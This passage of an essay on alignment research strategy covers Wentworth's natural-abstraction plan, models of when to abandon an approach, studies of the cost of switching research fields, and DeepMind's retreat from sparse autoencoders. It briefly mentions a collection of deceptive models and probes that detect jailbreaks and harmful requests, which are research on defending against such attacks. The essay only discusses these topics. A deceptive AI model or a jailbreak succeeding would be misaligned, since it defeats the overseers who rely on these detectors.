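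| Mathematical work | A first theory of abstraction | "Natural latents" in 2023 and 2024; a search for the next foothold in 2025 |
| The rest of the field | A workable paradigm within about five years | Wentworth largely gave up this hope in 2024 |
| Chance of success | Better than 50% | Below 50% in 2024 |

### Natural abstraction

Abstraction here means describing something by a short summary that leaves out most of the detail. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposes that for most systems, only a small part of the information about the system matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. If he is right, an AI that learns about the world will form concepts that people can recognise, such as "tree" or "car", even if nobody teaches it those words.

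His standard example is a gas in a box, where each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an observer who knew a velocity to one part in a trillion would lose it after about twelve collisions. An instrument a thousand times more precise would gain only three more. Soon the only information still useful for predicting the gas is its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligent AI, because the limit comes from the gas rather than the observer.

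Wentworth's "Telephone Theorem" generalises part of this: information that travels a long way through a system must be approximately conserved. The later work on natural latents makes the idea more precise. A latent is a variable that an observer infers without seeing it directly, such as the temperature of the gas. Take two separate regions of the gas, with states X₁ and X₂, and call the latent Λ. It is natural if it approximately meets two conditions:

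- **Redundancy:** an observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
- **Mediation:** once the observer knows Λ, neither region says anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Temperature passes both tests. People can measure it with a thermometer in either region, and once they know it, the positions of molecules on the left don't help them predict those on the right. Mediation ensures that the summary includes everything the regions share, while redundancy excludes anything specific to one region. Two observers who make the same predictions about the gas, and who both find such summaries, will therefore have found roughly the same information.

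Wentworth says that the earlier mathematics required infinite systems and handled approximations poorly, and that natural latents removed both limits. But he lists many remaining gaps in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). For example, the theory might identify the variables that belong in a gas law, but it provides little information about the law that connects them. He and Lorell were then looking for the next "foothold" and did not know what it would look like.

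They were looking in two directions. One was to study physical systems, as in the gas example, and ask which summaries suit them. The other was to train several neural networks on real-world data and see whether they learn to represent it in similar ways. Wentworth considers the second much less well understood and thinks it will probably need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of what networks learn. A commenter objected that the basic version of this theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible solution, whereas real training methods search only near their current solution. The commenter still thought the basic version was useful preparation for the realistic case.

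### Why he calls it a robust bottleneck

Wentworth does not feel bound to carry out his plan. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he contrasts a student who wants to become a doctor with somebody in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials. The student can follow a fixed plan because thousands of people have taken the same steps. Nobody in 1940 knew the steps to the amplifier, and the first plans people tried failed. Wentworth advises the inventor to look for robust bottlenecks instead. The inventor could learn to make prototypes quickly and find ways to measure the fields inside them. The purity of the silicon and the surfaces between materials turned out to matter a great deal, and an inventor with good measurements might have noticed this without planning to.

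Wentworth thinks abstraction plays this role in alignment. Interpretability researchers often find that one unit of a network responds to several unrelated things. In the 2023 version, he attributes this to researchers choosing units that are easy to measure, which may not be the ones the network uses. Theorists who study self-copying agents have to say what counts as a copy, and he thinks this is most of their problem. Even people who believe alignment first needs better moral philosophy need a way to make vague concepts precise. He hopes one theory of abstraction would help all three groups.

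There is some evidence that Wentworth is right about this bottleneck. By 2022 he saw Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, another alignment theorist, arriving at similar questions from different starting points. They were not entirely independent of him, since he and Garrabrant had discussed the subject in person, but one would still expect this convergence if the bottleneck were real.

The plan also remained useful when Wentworth reconsidered what to aim for. During 2022 he became less sure that human values were the right first target and began to take seriously the alternative of corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it. He made only small adjustments to the plan, because he expected to need a theory of abstraction for either target. With a fixed plan to build value learning, he might have had to start again.

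### The record after four years

The predictions have done less well than the general direction. In *The Plan*, Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. A year later he reported that this had basically not happened. An attempt to find abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, had also failed, although a test on a small image network had gone fairly well. He said that theory was advancing faster than he had expected and practice slightly more slowly. He noted that this can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality.

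The largest practical test came in late 2023 and early 2024, when Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside a network that generates pictures, so that a user could change something meaningful, such as the position of one person's head. They took the easiest shortcut at every stage. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) reports that the project didn't work very well and, worse, that they learned little from the failure. Wentworth called it "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying the theory to fluids had also produced nothing notable.

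A failure like this gives the researchers no strong reason to leave the programme, because the theory may be wrong or the shortcuts may have been too crude to test it. But three or four months of work on a real application also added almost nothing to the case for staying.

Wentworth's results can also be compared with an old estimate. He later said that in 2021 he had privately guessed the whole plan would take about eight years, roughly three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice. He expected the two kinds of work to overlap, and his public odds allowed for delays. Still, four years after that guess, he was looking for the next core concept and described the search as "wide open". In 2024 he and Lorell had estimated that they would need to become three or four times as productive to feel roughly on track. He thought this was possible because working with Lorell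 had already made him about three times as productive.

By Lakatos's standard, I would call the theory promising but unproven. It has become more general without accumulating exceptions, which is a good sign. But its mathematics has not predicted a surprising fact about a real network that somebody then confirmed, as Newtonian mechanics predicted Neptune. Wentworth meets Lakatos's demand for honesty better than most researchers, since much of the evidence against his plan comes from his own posts.

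### Too slow, and too few examples

Commenters on the 2025 update made both complaints more sharply. One, who had not followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024, thought Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress compared with how close he had said he was that year. This commenter also likened him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few observations to a general theory. To the commenter, natural latents seemed to lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular solid object and a general concept like "tree". The commenter would rather study many words closely and generalise slowly.

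Another commenter agreed, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas that no single theorem would replace. The second commenter guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had done as much as Wentworth for our understanding of concepts, and later said the number might be nearer 1,000. The first commenter strongly disagreed, and ranked Wentworth's work on the philosophy of alignment very highly despite doubting the mathematics.

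His earlier posts partly answer the criticisms about pace and examples. He wrote in 2024 that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people, which is a reason to admire the work but doesn't mean it is on schedule. The 2023 version describes testing the mathematics on a rigid object represented in four different ways, and on several simulated physical and chemical systems. He also warned that inexperienced theorists often go wrong by inventing convenient definitions. But his test cases are mostly physical systems, and the critics were asking about the concepts people use when they talk and think.

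That gap matters at the end of the plan, when Wentworth needs to find a suitable target among the AI's concepts. A concept like energy is natural because of how gases behave, but the first commenter suspected that "love" and "humour" depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not form them at all. Wentworth could then succeed completely with gases, trees and cars and still not find a target. Corrigibility might avoid this problem, but in 2022 he was not yet convinced that it was a single coherent concept.

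### What a robust bottleneck bets on

Work on a bottleneck can still be useful if researchers are wrong about the route. Suppose there are five possible routes to alignment, each with a 20% chance of being the right one, and three of them need a theory of abstraction. Work on the theory then has a 60% chance of being needed, compared with 20% for work that helps on only one route.

But somebody also has to finish the theory in time. If the chance of that is one in four, the 60% falls to 15%. A narrower project with a 20% chance of being needed and a 90% chance of success comes to 18%, which is slightly better. I made these numbers up, and a modest change would reverse the result. Whatever the numbers, the three routes are not three independent chances, because the work fails on all of them if no general theory of abstraction exists or if it takes forty years.

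The count of routes is also open to question. Wentworth says that abstraction is the most robust bottleneck among plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed", and he thinks the common plans that don't need it are doomed. He gave a version of one such plan, training models with human feedback and fixing problems as they appear, about a 10% chance of working, because people make systematic errors when they judge answers and can't fix problems they don't notice. These are good reasons, and Kosoy's objections to the incrementalist metastrategy are similar, but the field is divided over them. Someone who gives ordinary training and testing a 60% chance of working will consider abstraction a much less important bottleneck for the same set of plans.

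The inventor of 1940 made a safer bet, because fast prototypes and good measurements would have helped with almost any design and would presumably have been useful within months. The five researchers' collection of deceptive models is closer to this than to a theory of abstraction, since they could build part of it in a year and both camps could use that part. If a bottleneck takes a decade to clear, clearing it is itself a research programme, and the people working on it also need to ask when to stay and when to leave.

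Wentworth said in 2021 and again in 2023 that he would shift strategy a lot only if the time left fell to about 18 to 24 months, which he thought was long enough to build something from whatever he understood by then. This is his clearest condition for changing course, and he did not name a result that would persuade him to give up on abstraction. In 2024 he thought AI that could improve itself was either two or three years away or about ten, and leaned towards the longer estimate. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist during 2027, and if that is the event he meant, the time to change strategy has already come.

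## What an early test is worth and what changing direction costs

Wentworth's clearest reason to change course would be a shortage of time. A research group may also learn early whether its approach can work, and it can often learn this sooner by reordering its work.

### The most informative step first

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes a way to choose that order in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). He made little progress for more than a year before adopting it, and then finished a project every four months on average. He says other changes helped too, so his record is weak evidence for the method, but the reasoning behind it is easy to check independently.

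Steinhardt considers a project with several parts, all of which must succeed. People tend to start with the easiest part, then meet a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the plan, along with most of the easy work. Starting with the hardest part avoids this but can also waste time, because that part may take months when a quick check of another part would have ended the project in a week. He advises starting with the part that is most informative per unit of time.

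Suppose the theorists in the group of five need two things before they can try out their theory of deception. Step X is software that translates a recorded conversation into the theory's notation. It takes one month and succeeds 90% of the time. Step Y is a definition that sorts ten agreed cases correctly, which takes two months and succeeds 40% of the time. If either step fails, they stop. The average time they spend depends on the order:

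- X first: 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 months
- Y first: 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4 months

Y should come first although it takes twice as long, because it is six times as likely to end the project.

The general rule is to divide each step's time by its chance of failure and take the steps in order from the lowest result to the highest. Here X scores 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and Y scores 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3, so Y goes first. If the steps are independent, this gives the best order for a list of any length, because swapping two adjacent steps shortens the average time whenever the first has the higher score. Steinhardt worked out the comparison for two steps and thought that a longer list would require comparing every possible order, which is unnecessary when the steps are independent.

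This version of the rule assumes that a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also considers steps that can fail at any moment, with a constant risk. If such a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is ln(1/p) ÷ T, and the step with the highest rate should come first. The two versions sometimes put steps in a different order. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures become apparent only at the end, the easy task should come first. With a constant risk, the hard task should come first because its failure rate is slightly higher, at 0.0038 per minute against 0.0035. The probabilities are guesses, so close cases like this one don't deserve much thought.

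Often it is better still to find a quick check for every step before doing any of them in full. Someone who needs a huge dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before arranging storage for the rest. Someone building a system with one very difficult component can put in a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers, to see how well the whole system would work if that component were perfect. The theorists could likewise write down by hand what each system in their ten cases believes and wants, and see whether the definition works with this perfect information. If it still fails, they don't need to spend a year on tools for reading beliefs out of a neural network.

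But a failed check is often hard to interpret. Steinhardt notes that a single experiment may cover about 0.1% of the ways to carry out an approach, so its failure alone is little evidence about the rest. He asks why each attempt failed, and treats an approach as ruled out only when he has a solid argument that it cannot work. Wentworth and Lorell did not get such an argument from their image editor, which is why they learned so little from it. A commenter on a forum post that shared the essay pointed to a psychological obstacle too, remarking that even smart people shy away, without quite realising it, from the part of a project that could show them they are doing the wrong thing.

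The theorists' project has a 36% chance of success whatever the order of the steps. Testing early saves them time, which is valuable only if they have something else to do with it.

### A test after one year

Suppose a group has six years and knows of three approaches to its problem. Approach A takes all six years and has a 30% chance of being viable, meaning that it will succeed if the group finishes it. Approaches B and C each take three years and have a 12% chance of being viable. These numbers are made up, chosen so that A is the single approach most likely to succeed.

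If the group commits to A, it has a 30% chance of success. If it tries B and then C, it fails only if both fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.88², or 22.6%. With no further information, the group should commit to A, even though this gives it only one attempt.

Now suppose that the first year of work on A includes a perfect test of whether A is viable. If A passes, the group carries on. If A fails, the group has five years left, which is enough for B but not for both B and C. Its chance of success is now

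0.30 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 38.4%.

The test adds 8.4 percentage points without improving A. The whole gain comes from cases in which the group would otherwise have spent five more years on something that could not work.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Let f be the probability that the test rejects A when A is viable. Each such error replaces a certain success with a 12% chance of one, so the total chance of success becomes 38.4% − 26.4% × f. Testing beats commitment only while f is below about 32%. When f reaches that level, an A that has failed its test still has a 12% chance of being viable, the same as B, so the group has no reason to prefer either.

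The opposite mistake does less harm. Let g be the probability that the test passes A when A cannot work. The group then carries on with A and misses its 12% chance with B, which lowers the total by a further 8.4% × g. The losses from the two mistakes add up, so if g is 50%, the test is worth following only while f is below about 16%.

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A for six years | 30.0% |
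| B, then C | 22.6% |
| Test A after one year, move to B if it fails; perfect test | 38.4% |
| The same, but the test rejects 20% of viable cases | 33.1% |
| The same, and the test also passes 50% of hopeless cases | 28.9% |
| Perfect test, but the move cuts B's chance to 6% | 34.2% |

The group in the fifth row would do better to ignore its test, which rejects one sound approach in five and catches half of the unsound ones. Many real tests of a young approach may be no better, so a group that has no idea how often its test rejects sound approaches can't tell whether following it helps.

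Changing approach also takes time. After a failed test the group has five years left and B needs three, so in the model the group can spend up to two years learning how to work on B without lowering its chance of success. If retraining takes any longer, the group cannot finish B and the whole gain from switching disappears. In practice the loss would be more gradual, for example because newcomers to B do the work less well. If switching halved B's chance of success to 6%, a perfect test would still give the group a 34.2% chance of success overall, but a fallible test would be worth following only if f were below about 15%.

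Forecasts of advanced AI differ widely, so an alignment group may also have less time than it thinks. Suppose there is a probability q that only four years remain, and the group does not find out until the time is up. Without a test, A can succeed only if the group gets the full six years, so its chance of success is 30% × (1 − q). If the group does B and then C, it always finishes B but finishes C only if it gets six years, so its chance of success is 22.6% − 10.6% × q. A is the better choice only if q is below about 38%.

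A perfect test changes this a good deal. Its total is 38.4% − 30% × q, which is higher than the total for doing B and then C until q reaches about 81%. But this result depends on switching immediately. In the short case, the test leaves exactly three of the four years, which is just enough for B, so one month of retraining would leave too little time.

The model's result depends on several assumptions. The group knows how long each approach takes and works on one at a time. The test adds no time because the first year of A is ordinary work on A. If the test needed even a few extra months, A could no longer be ready in time. Partial results count for nothing, which understates A's value, since five years of work on a six-year approach would probably produce something others could use. The model also treats the three approaches as independent, which favours switching. If A fails because the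 problem is harder than anyone thought, B's chance of success is probably lower too.

### The pivot penalty

The cost of a move in the model is a guess. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures something close to it across most of science. Its main analysis covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025).

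They measure a pivot by what people cite. For each paper, they count how often its references come from each journal, and do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. This gives two lists of numbers, u and v, and the size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity between them:

pivot size = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The result is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if none of the journals overlap. For example, if a researcher's earlier papers cite a physics journal three times and a chemistry journal four times, and the next paper cites the physics journal three times and a biology journal four times, the pivot size is 1 − 9 ÷ 25 = 0.64. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivot sizes. For patents, they use the technology classes of the earlier patents an inventor cites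 instead of journals.

The further researchers moved, the less impact their work had. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest pivots received about 55% fewer. On a 0-to-100 ranking within the same field and year, the smallest pivots averaged 58 and the largest 36. Large pivots were also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints and found that virtually all those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

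Hill and colleagues checked how often papers reached the top 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of their field by citations, and found that the disadvantage of large pivots grew as the threshold rose. Large pivots therefore did not offer a better chance of spectacular success in return for more frequent disappointment. They tended to combine sources that other papers rarely combine, but lacked the grounding in conventional combinations that the most influential papers tend to have.

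During the COVID-19 pandemic, strong demand for research on the disease raised the rewards of working on it but did not remove the disadvantage of newcomers. Hill and colleagues collected about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020, when researchers moved to the topic from many fields, including one with a pivot size of 0.95. The papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by the share of its journal's earlier papers that had become highly cited. Papers on COVID-19 generally did well, but Nature Asia reports that their impact fell markedly the further their authors had moved from their earlier work.

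These comparisons might only show that people move when their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers pushed by an outside event, the retraction of a paper they had cited but not written. Across 13,455 retracted papers, about 165,000 researchers had cited at least one before its retraction, and 18,505 had done so at least twice. The comparison group had published at a similar rate and cited different papers from the same journal and year. After the retractions, the affected researchers moved further from their earlier work than the others did, and the impact of their papers fell.

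This is much better evidence that moving has a downside, but it has two weaknesses as a guide for the group with approach A. A retraction may itself harm researchers by casting doubt on work they had built on the retracted paper. The researchers in the comparison group also still had a sound line of work to continue, whereas a group whose approach has just failed its test must choose between moving and staying with something that probably doesn't work. Hill and colleagues did not compare those two options.

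### Objections to the measure

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) independently assesses an earlier version of the study. The evaluator praised the measure and the data, but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also asked whether the timing of rewards or changes in journal preferences could explain the results, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

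Hill and colleagues largely address the last point in the published version. They repeated the analysis with 154 broad fields instead of some 40,000 journals and still found a penalty. They also found similar results when they counted citations over two, five and ten years after publication, so papers with large pivots are not simply cited later.

But rewards could also come late in a way that longer citation windows do not pick up. Suppose a chemist moves into neuroscience, writes three weak papers while learning the subject, and then spends ten productive years there. The first papers count as large pivots. After three years, all her recent work is in neuroscience, so her best papers count as small pivots. The measure thus counts her weak early papers against moving and her later, better ones in favor of staying put. Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with everything its author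 had written before, and the penalty remained. This only partly solves the problem, because the early neuroscience papers soon become a large part of that record. Their figures are best read as a measure of how much a researcher's work suffers on entering a new subject, and they do not show that the chemist was wrong to move.

Citations are an imperfect measure of value, but Hill and colleagues also looked at the market value of about 802,000 patents from publicly traded companies. They used estimates based on how the company's share price moved on the day each patent was issued. Patents with larger pivots were worth substantially less by this measure. Later patents also cited papers with large pivots less often. All of these measures depend on other people noticing the work and using it, so a result that persuaded one company not to deploy a dangerous system would hardly affect them.

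Changing direction may benefit the field even when it sets the researcher back. If ten people each spend two disappointing years entering a neglected subject and one of them opens it up, the average newcomer looks unsuccessful, but science is better off. In an editorial on the study, *Nature* similarly argued that science should encourage people to explore new fields, according to Academica's summary, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

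*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for changing discipline even among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have had little time to build up expertise or a reputation that they could lose by moving. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. This could mean that admissions committees distrust outsiders more than they should, but there is some support for their caution, because those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

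### Trying proteins nobody has tried

A research organisation can also explore without asking anyone to change field. Zhuo (2022) estimates the value of this kind of exploration in *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural-biology laboratories. From 2000 to 2015 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion on a programme to determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which can help people design drugs. The records cover 961,260 attempts to determine the shapes of 335,553 proteins, with the date and result of each stage. About 98% of the attempts failed, and the laboratories tried 71% of the proteins only once.

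Zhuo concentrates on the four largest laboratories, which started about 35 trials each on an average day. They used machine learning to predict which trials would succeed, and updated the predictions as results came in. Zhuo's 2023 presentation of *Exploit or Explore?* shows the choice that one laboratory faced on 30 May 2009. It could make a ninth attempt at a human protein connected with disease, after eight failures, with a predicted 6.9% chance of success. Or it could make a first attempt at a bacterial protein, unlike most it had studied, with a predicted chance of 0.12%. The human protein looks far better if only the next result matters, but the laboratory would learn more from the bacterial protein because it hardly knew that kind of molecule.

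To study how the laboratories weighed such choices, Zhuo fitted a model in which the value of each trial is its expected payoff plus a bonus for exploring. The main part of the bonus is √(θ ÷ j), where j is the number of the trial on that protein and θ measures how much the laboratory cares about exploring. This part is √θ for the bacterial protein's first trial and a third of that for the human protein's ninth. A second term lowers the value of returning to proteins that the laboratory has not worked on for a long time. Zhuo rejected the hypothesis that θ was zero for each of the four laboratories. Zhuo then used the fitted model to simulate their work from 2005 onwards, and the simulated output was within 10% of their actual output.

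Zhuo then removed the bonus and reran the simulation, so that the laboratories always chose the trials with the best expected payoff. They tried 82% fewer proteins, published 51% fewer distinct structures and received 57% fewer citations. In the one laboratory that Zhuo charts by year, output in 2005 was as high without exploration as with it, so a comparison after one year would have shown no benefit from exploring. Without exploration, output then declined steadily as the laboratory used up the good projects it already knew about.

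Trying many proteins mattered more than learning from the results. When Zhuo simulated laboratories that explored but did not use machine learning to update their predictions, publications fell by only 7% and citations by 9%.

The 51% comes from a simulation rather than an experiment. Zhuo had to estimate the chance that each simulated trial would succeed, and let the simulated laboratories choose only proteins that the real ones had tried. The comparison is also with no exploration at all, so it doesn't show that the laboratories would have gained by exploring more than they did. The NIH had set up the programme partly to reach unfamiliar proteins. It rewarded novelty and supplied many of the projects, which probably made exploration more attractive than it would be for most research groups.

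### How much of this applies to alignment

The two studies concern different kinds of change. Hill and colleagues found that people do worse when they change direction, and the largest pivots they studied are changes of subject. Zhuo found that laboratories do much better when they try unfamiliar things, but these laboratories applied the same general procedure to thousands of proteins, so their staff did not have to learn a new science for each one. The laboratories were committed to an approach and explored among projects. A group could follow both findings by testing many small projects within an approach and changing the approach itself only for a strong reason.

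Most moves within alignment fall between these cases. A researcher who switches from training classifiers on a model's internal activity to another interpretability method would cite much of the same literature, so the pivot would be small. A mathematician who leaves the theory of agents to train language models would make a much larger one. Hill and colleagues' database includes preprints but would miss much of what alignment researchers write, including Wentworth's and Kosoy's posts, so nobody can simply look up the penalty for such a move.

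The largest measured penalty can still be a rough stress test for the model. Papers with the largest pivots received about a third as many citations as those with the smallest. If moving to B reduced its chance of success by the same proportion, from 12% to about 4%, a perfect test of A would raise the total chance of success only from 30% to about 33%. A fallible test would then be worth following only if it rejected fewer than about 10% of viable approaches. This is probably too pessimistic for a young field, where people already working on B may have only a few years' head start. But the pandemic researchers were also entering a new topic, and those from distant fields still did worse, even though they, unlike alignment researchers, could draw on established sciences such as virology.

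Zhuo's result is harder to transfer to alignment. The laboratories could tell during each trial whether a stage had worked, and at the end whether they had a structure. With almost a million trials, they could find out how often a given kind of protein failed and treat a single failure as ordinary. An alignment group may try three approaches in ten years and disagree about whether any of them succeeded, so it can't learn f from its own record. Researchers also dispute whether interpretability is a sound approach that the field has already rejected.

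History might provide a rough estimate of f. A group could take twenty methods from other sciences that eventually worked, look up what each had achieved after a year, and ask whether it would have passed a test like the one the group plans to use. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, would have failed a test based on the Moon's orbit. If more than six of the twenty would have failed, f is close to the 32% at which even the easiest kind of switch in the model stops being worthwhile. The sample would be small and the judgements debatable, but the group would have some basis for its stopping rule. To estimate g as well, it would need methods that never worked, which are harder to find because fewer people wrote about them.

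How much a group loses by changing direction is easier to influence. In the model, the group has to retrain because everybody spent the first year on A. Two of the five people in the group would rather do interpretability. If they spend the first year on a small interpretability project while the other three test the theory, the test may be less reliable because fewer people are working on it. But if the theory fails, the three theorists will have colleagues who already know the literature, have working tools and can tell them which mistakes to avoid.

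## When to abandon an approach: the dispute over interpretability

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, which would have meant explaining every step by which a trained network turns its input into its output. The team now uses whatever it can learn about a model to work on particular safety problems, and calls this "pragmatic interpretability". The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision and urges other researchers to make the same change. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change the day after the announcement in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

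Earlier in 2025 the team had stopped prioritizing one method, the sparse autoencoder. By the end of the year it had also dropped the aim the method was meant to serve.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list in a more readable form. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

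f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here f is a much longer list, whose entries researchers call features, and σ sets most of them to zero. The second formula uses the remaining features to rebuild the original activations as closely as possible. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features. One autoencoder from the tests below has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 59 are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept, so that the short list of active features would show which concepts a model was using.

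In April 2024, the Google DeepMind team's two main goals were to study the basic properties of sparse autoencoders and to apply them to larger models. If the method had given a readable version of any activation, it would have made most other interpretability work easier.

### A year of better scores

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so the team could not check whether the features were correct. Instead, it measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. The team made progress on this measure by finding designs with lower error, and the method still worked when researchers applied it to very large models.

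The team later had trouble saying what the lower error meant. An autoencoder with no error would be extremely useful, but nobody expects to build one. If a new design cuts the error from 20% to 15%, researchers still don't know whether it would help them catch a deceptive model, because the signs of deception may be in the 15% that is still missing. Google DeepMind now thinks it learned little about its original hope in the first six months after Anthropic researchers popularised the method in 2023. The better scores resembled the repairs that Lakatos thought typical of a degenerating programme, since they did not by themselves lead to new predictions.

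A second common measure, the average readability of the features, could also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of the team, describe an extreme case in their 2025 account of its negative results. An autoencoder might have 100,000 features, of which 97,000 each recognise one pair of words and the other 3,000 copy the activations in an unreadable form. Average readability would be very high, although the unreadable features would account for nearly all of the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

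### Comparisons with simpler methods

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with hard problems, they should already do something that simpler tools could not. Their test task was detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, and the simpler tool was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected a probe restricted to a few readable autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar data, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

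They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The new examples included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a harmful example above a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

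The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on activations rebuilt by the original autoencoders, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered for the task.

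The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmless from harmful examples very well, and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before the final comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed.

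Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They asked whether adding probes based on autoencoders would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on one set of data, and that method is then scored on another. With plenty of good data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. Adding the probes brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary one.

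Kantamneni and Engels describe in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how several promising results disappeared when they tried harder to find a good baseline. When they let the autoencoder probes use every word of a text instead of only the last, the share of tasks on which these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once an ordinary probe could use every word too. They also found that newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores but were not significantly better at the tasks. This result is the strongest evidence against the 2024 measures, because it directly tests whether they tracked usefulness.

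A commenter objected that even a perfect autoencoder might fail this test. Kantamneni and Engels had taken activations from the same layer for every task, and a model may have no simple representation of the relevant concept at that layer. An ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues, but a probe limited to a few features can't. Someone replied that the results matter little to people who only want to use autoencoders to discover things they weren't looking for, but that autoencoders would be much less useful than many had hoped if that were all they could do.

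The third test concerned "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One small model answered 560 correctly, but many of these were probably guesses, so the researchers kept only the 172 questions that it got right in all 24 possible orders of the four answers.

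One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect. Setting it to about −20 made the model switch from the right answer on a sample question to a wrong one, in which it had more than 99% confidence, and did very little damage to its handling of other text. The results were less impressive on a second model, where Farrell and colleagues changed many features at once to remove knowledge of several topics. They could remove about as much knowledge as an existing method that retrains the model, but did more damage to its answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The damage to its predictions of ordinary web text seemed smaller.

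Later work partly reverses this result. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that an altered procedure preserves harmless knowledge better than both the retraining method and Farrell and colleagues' procedure. If so, the autoencoder failed the original test partly because of how people had used it. A group that drops a method after such a test risks a false rejection, and in the earlier model a test is worth following only if false rejections are uncommon.

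### How much the failures prove

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result justified a change of direction by itself. They gave more weight to other researchers' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations), and to how few convincing successes there were. They argued that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should be easier to find tasks on which autoencoders beat simpler methods.

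The strength of this argument depends on how independent the failures are. Suppose a great advance would win on half the tasks people tried, and a mediocre method on one in ten. Starting from even odds, four independent failures would multiply the odds of a great advance by (0.5 ÷ 0.9)⁴, or about 0.095, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 9%. If all four failures have the same cause, they count as one, and the probability falls only to about 36%.

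The real failures were somewhere in between. Nanda helped write the study of 113 tasks, Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team helped write the one on unlearning, and all three tests described above relied at least partly on the team's own published autoencoders. A shared flaw in those autoencoders could have affected every result. On the other hand, these researchers had little reason to look for negative results. Kantamneni and Engels say they really wanted the method to win.

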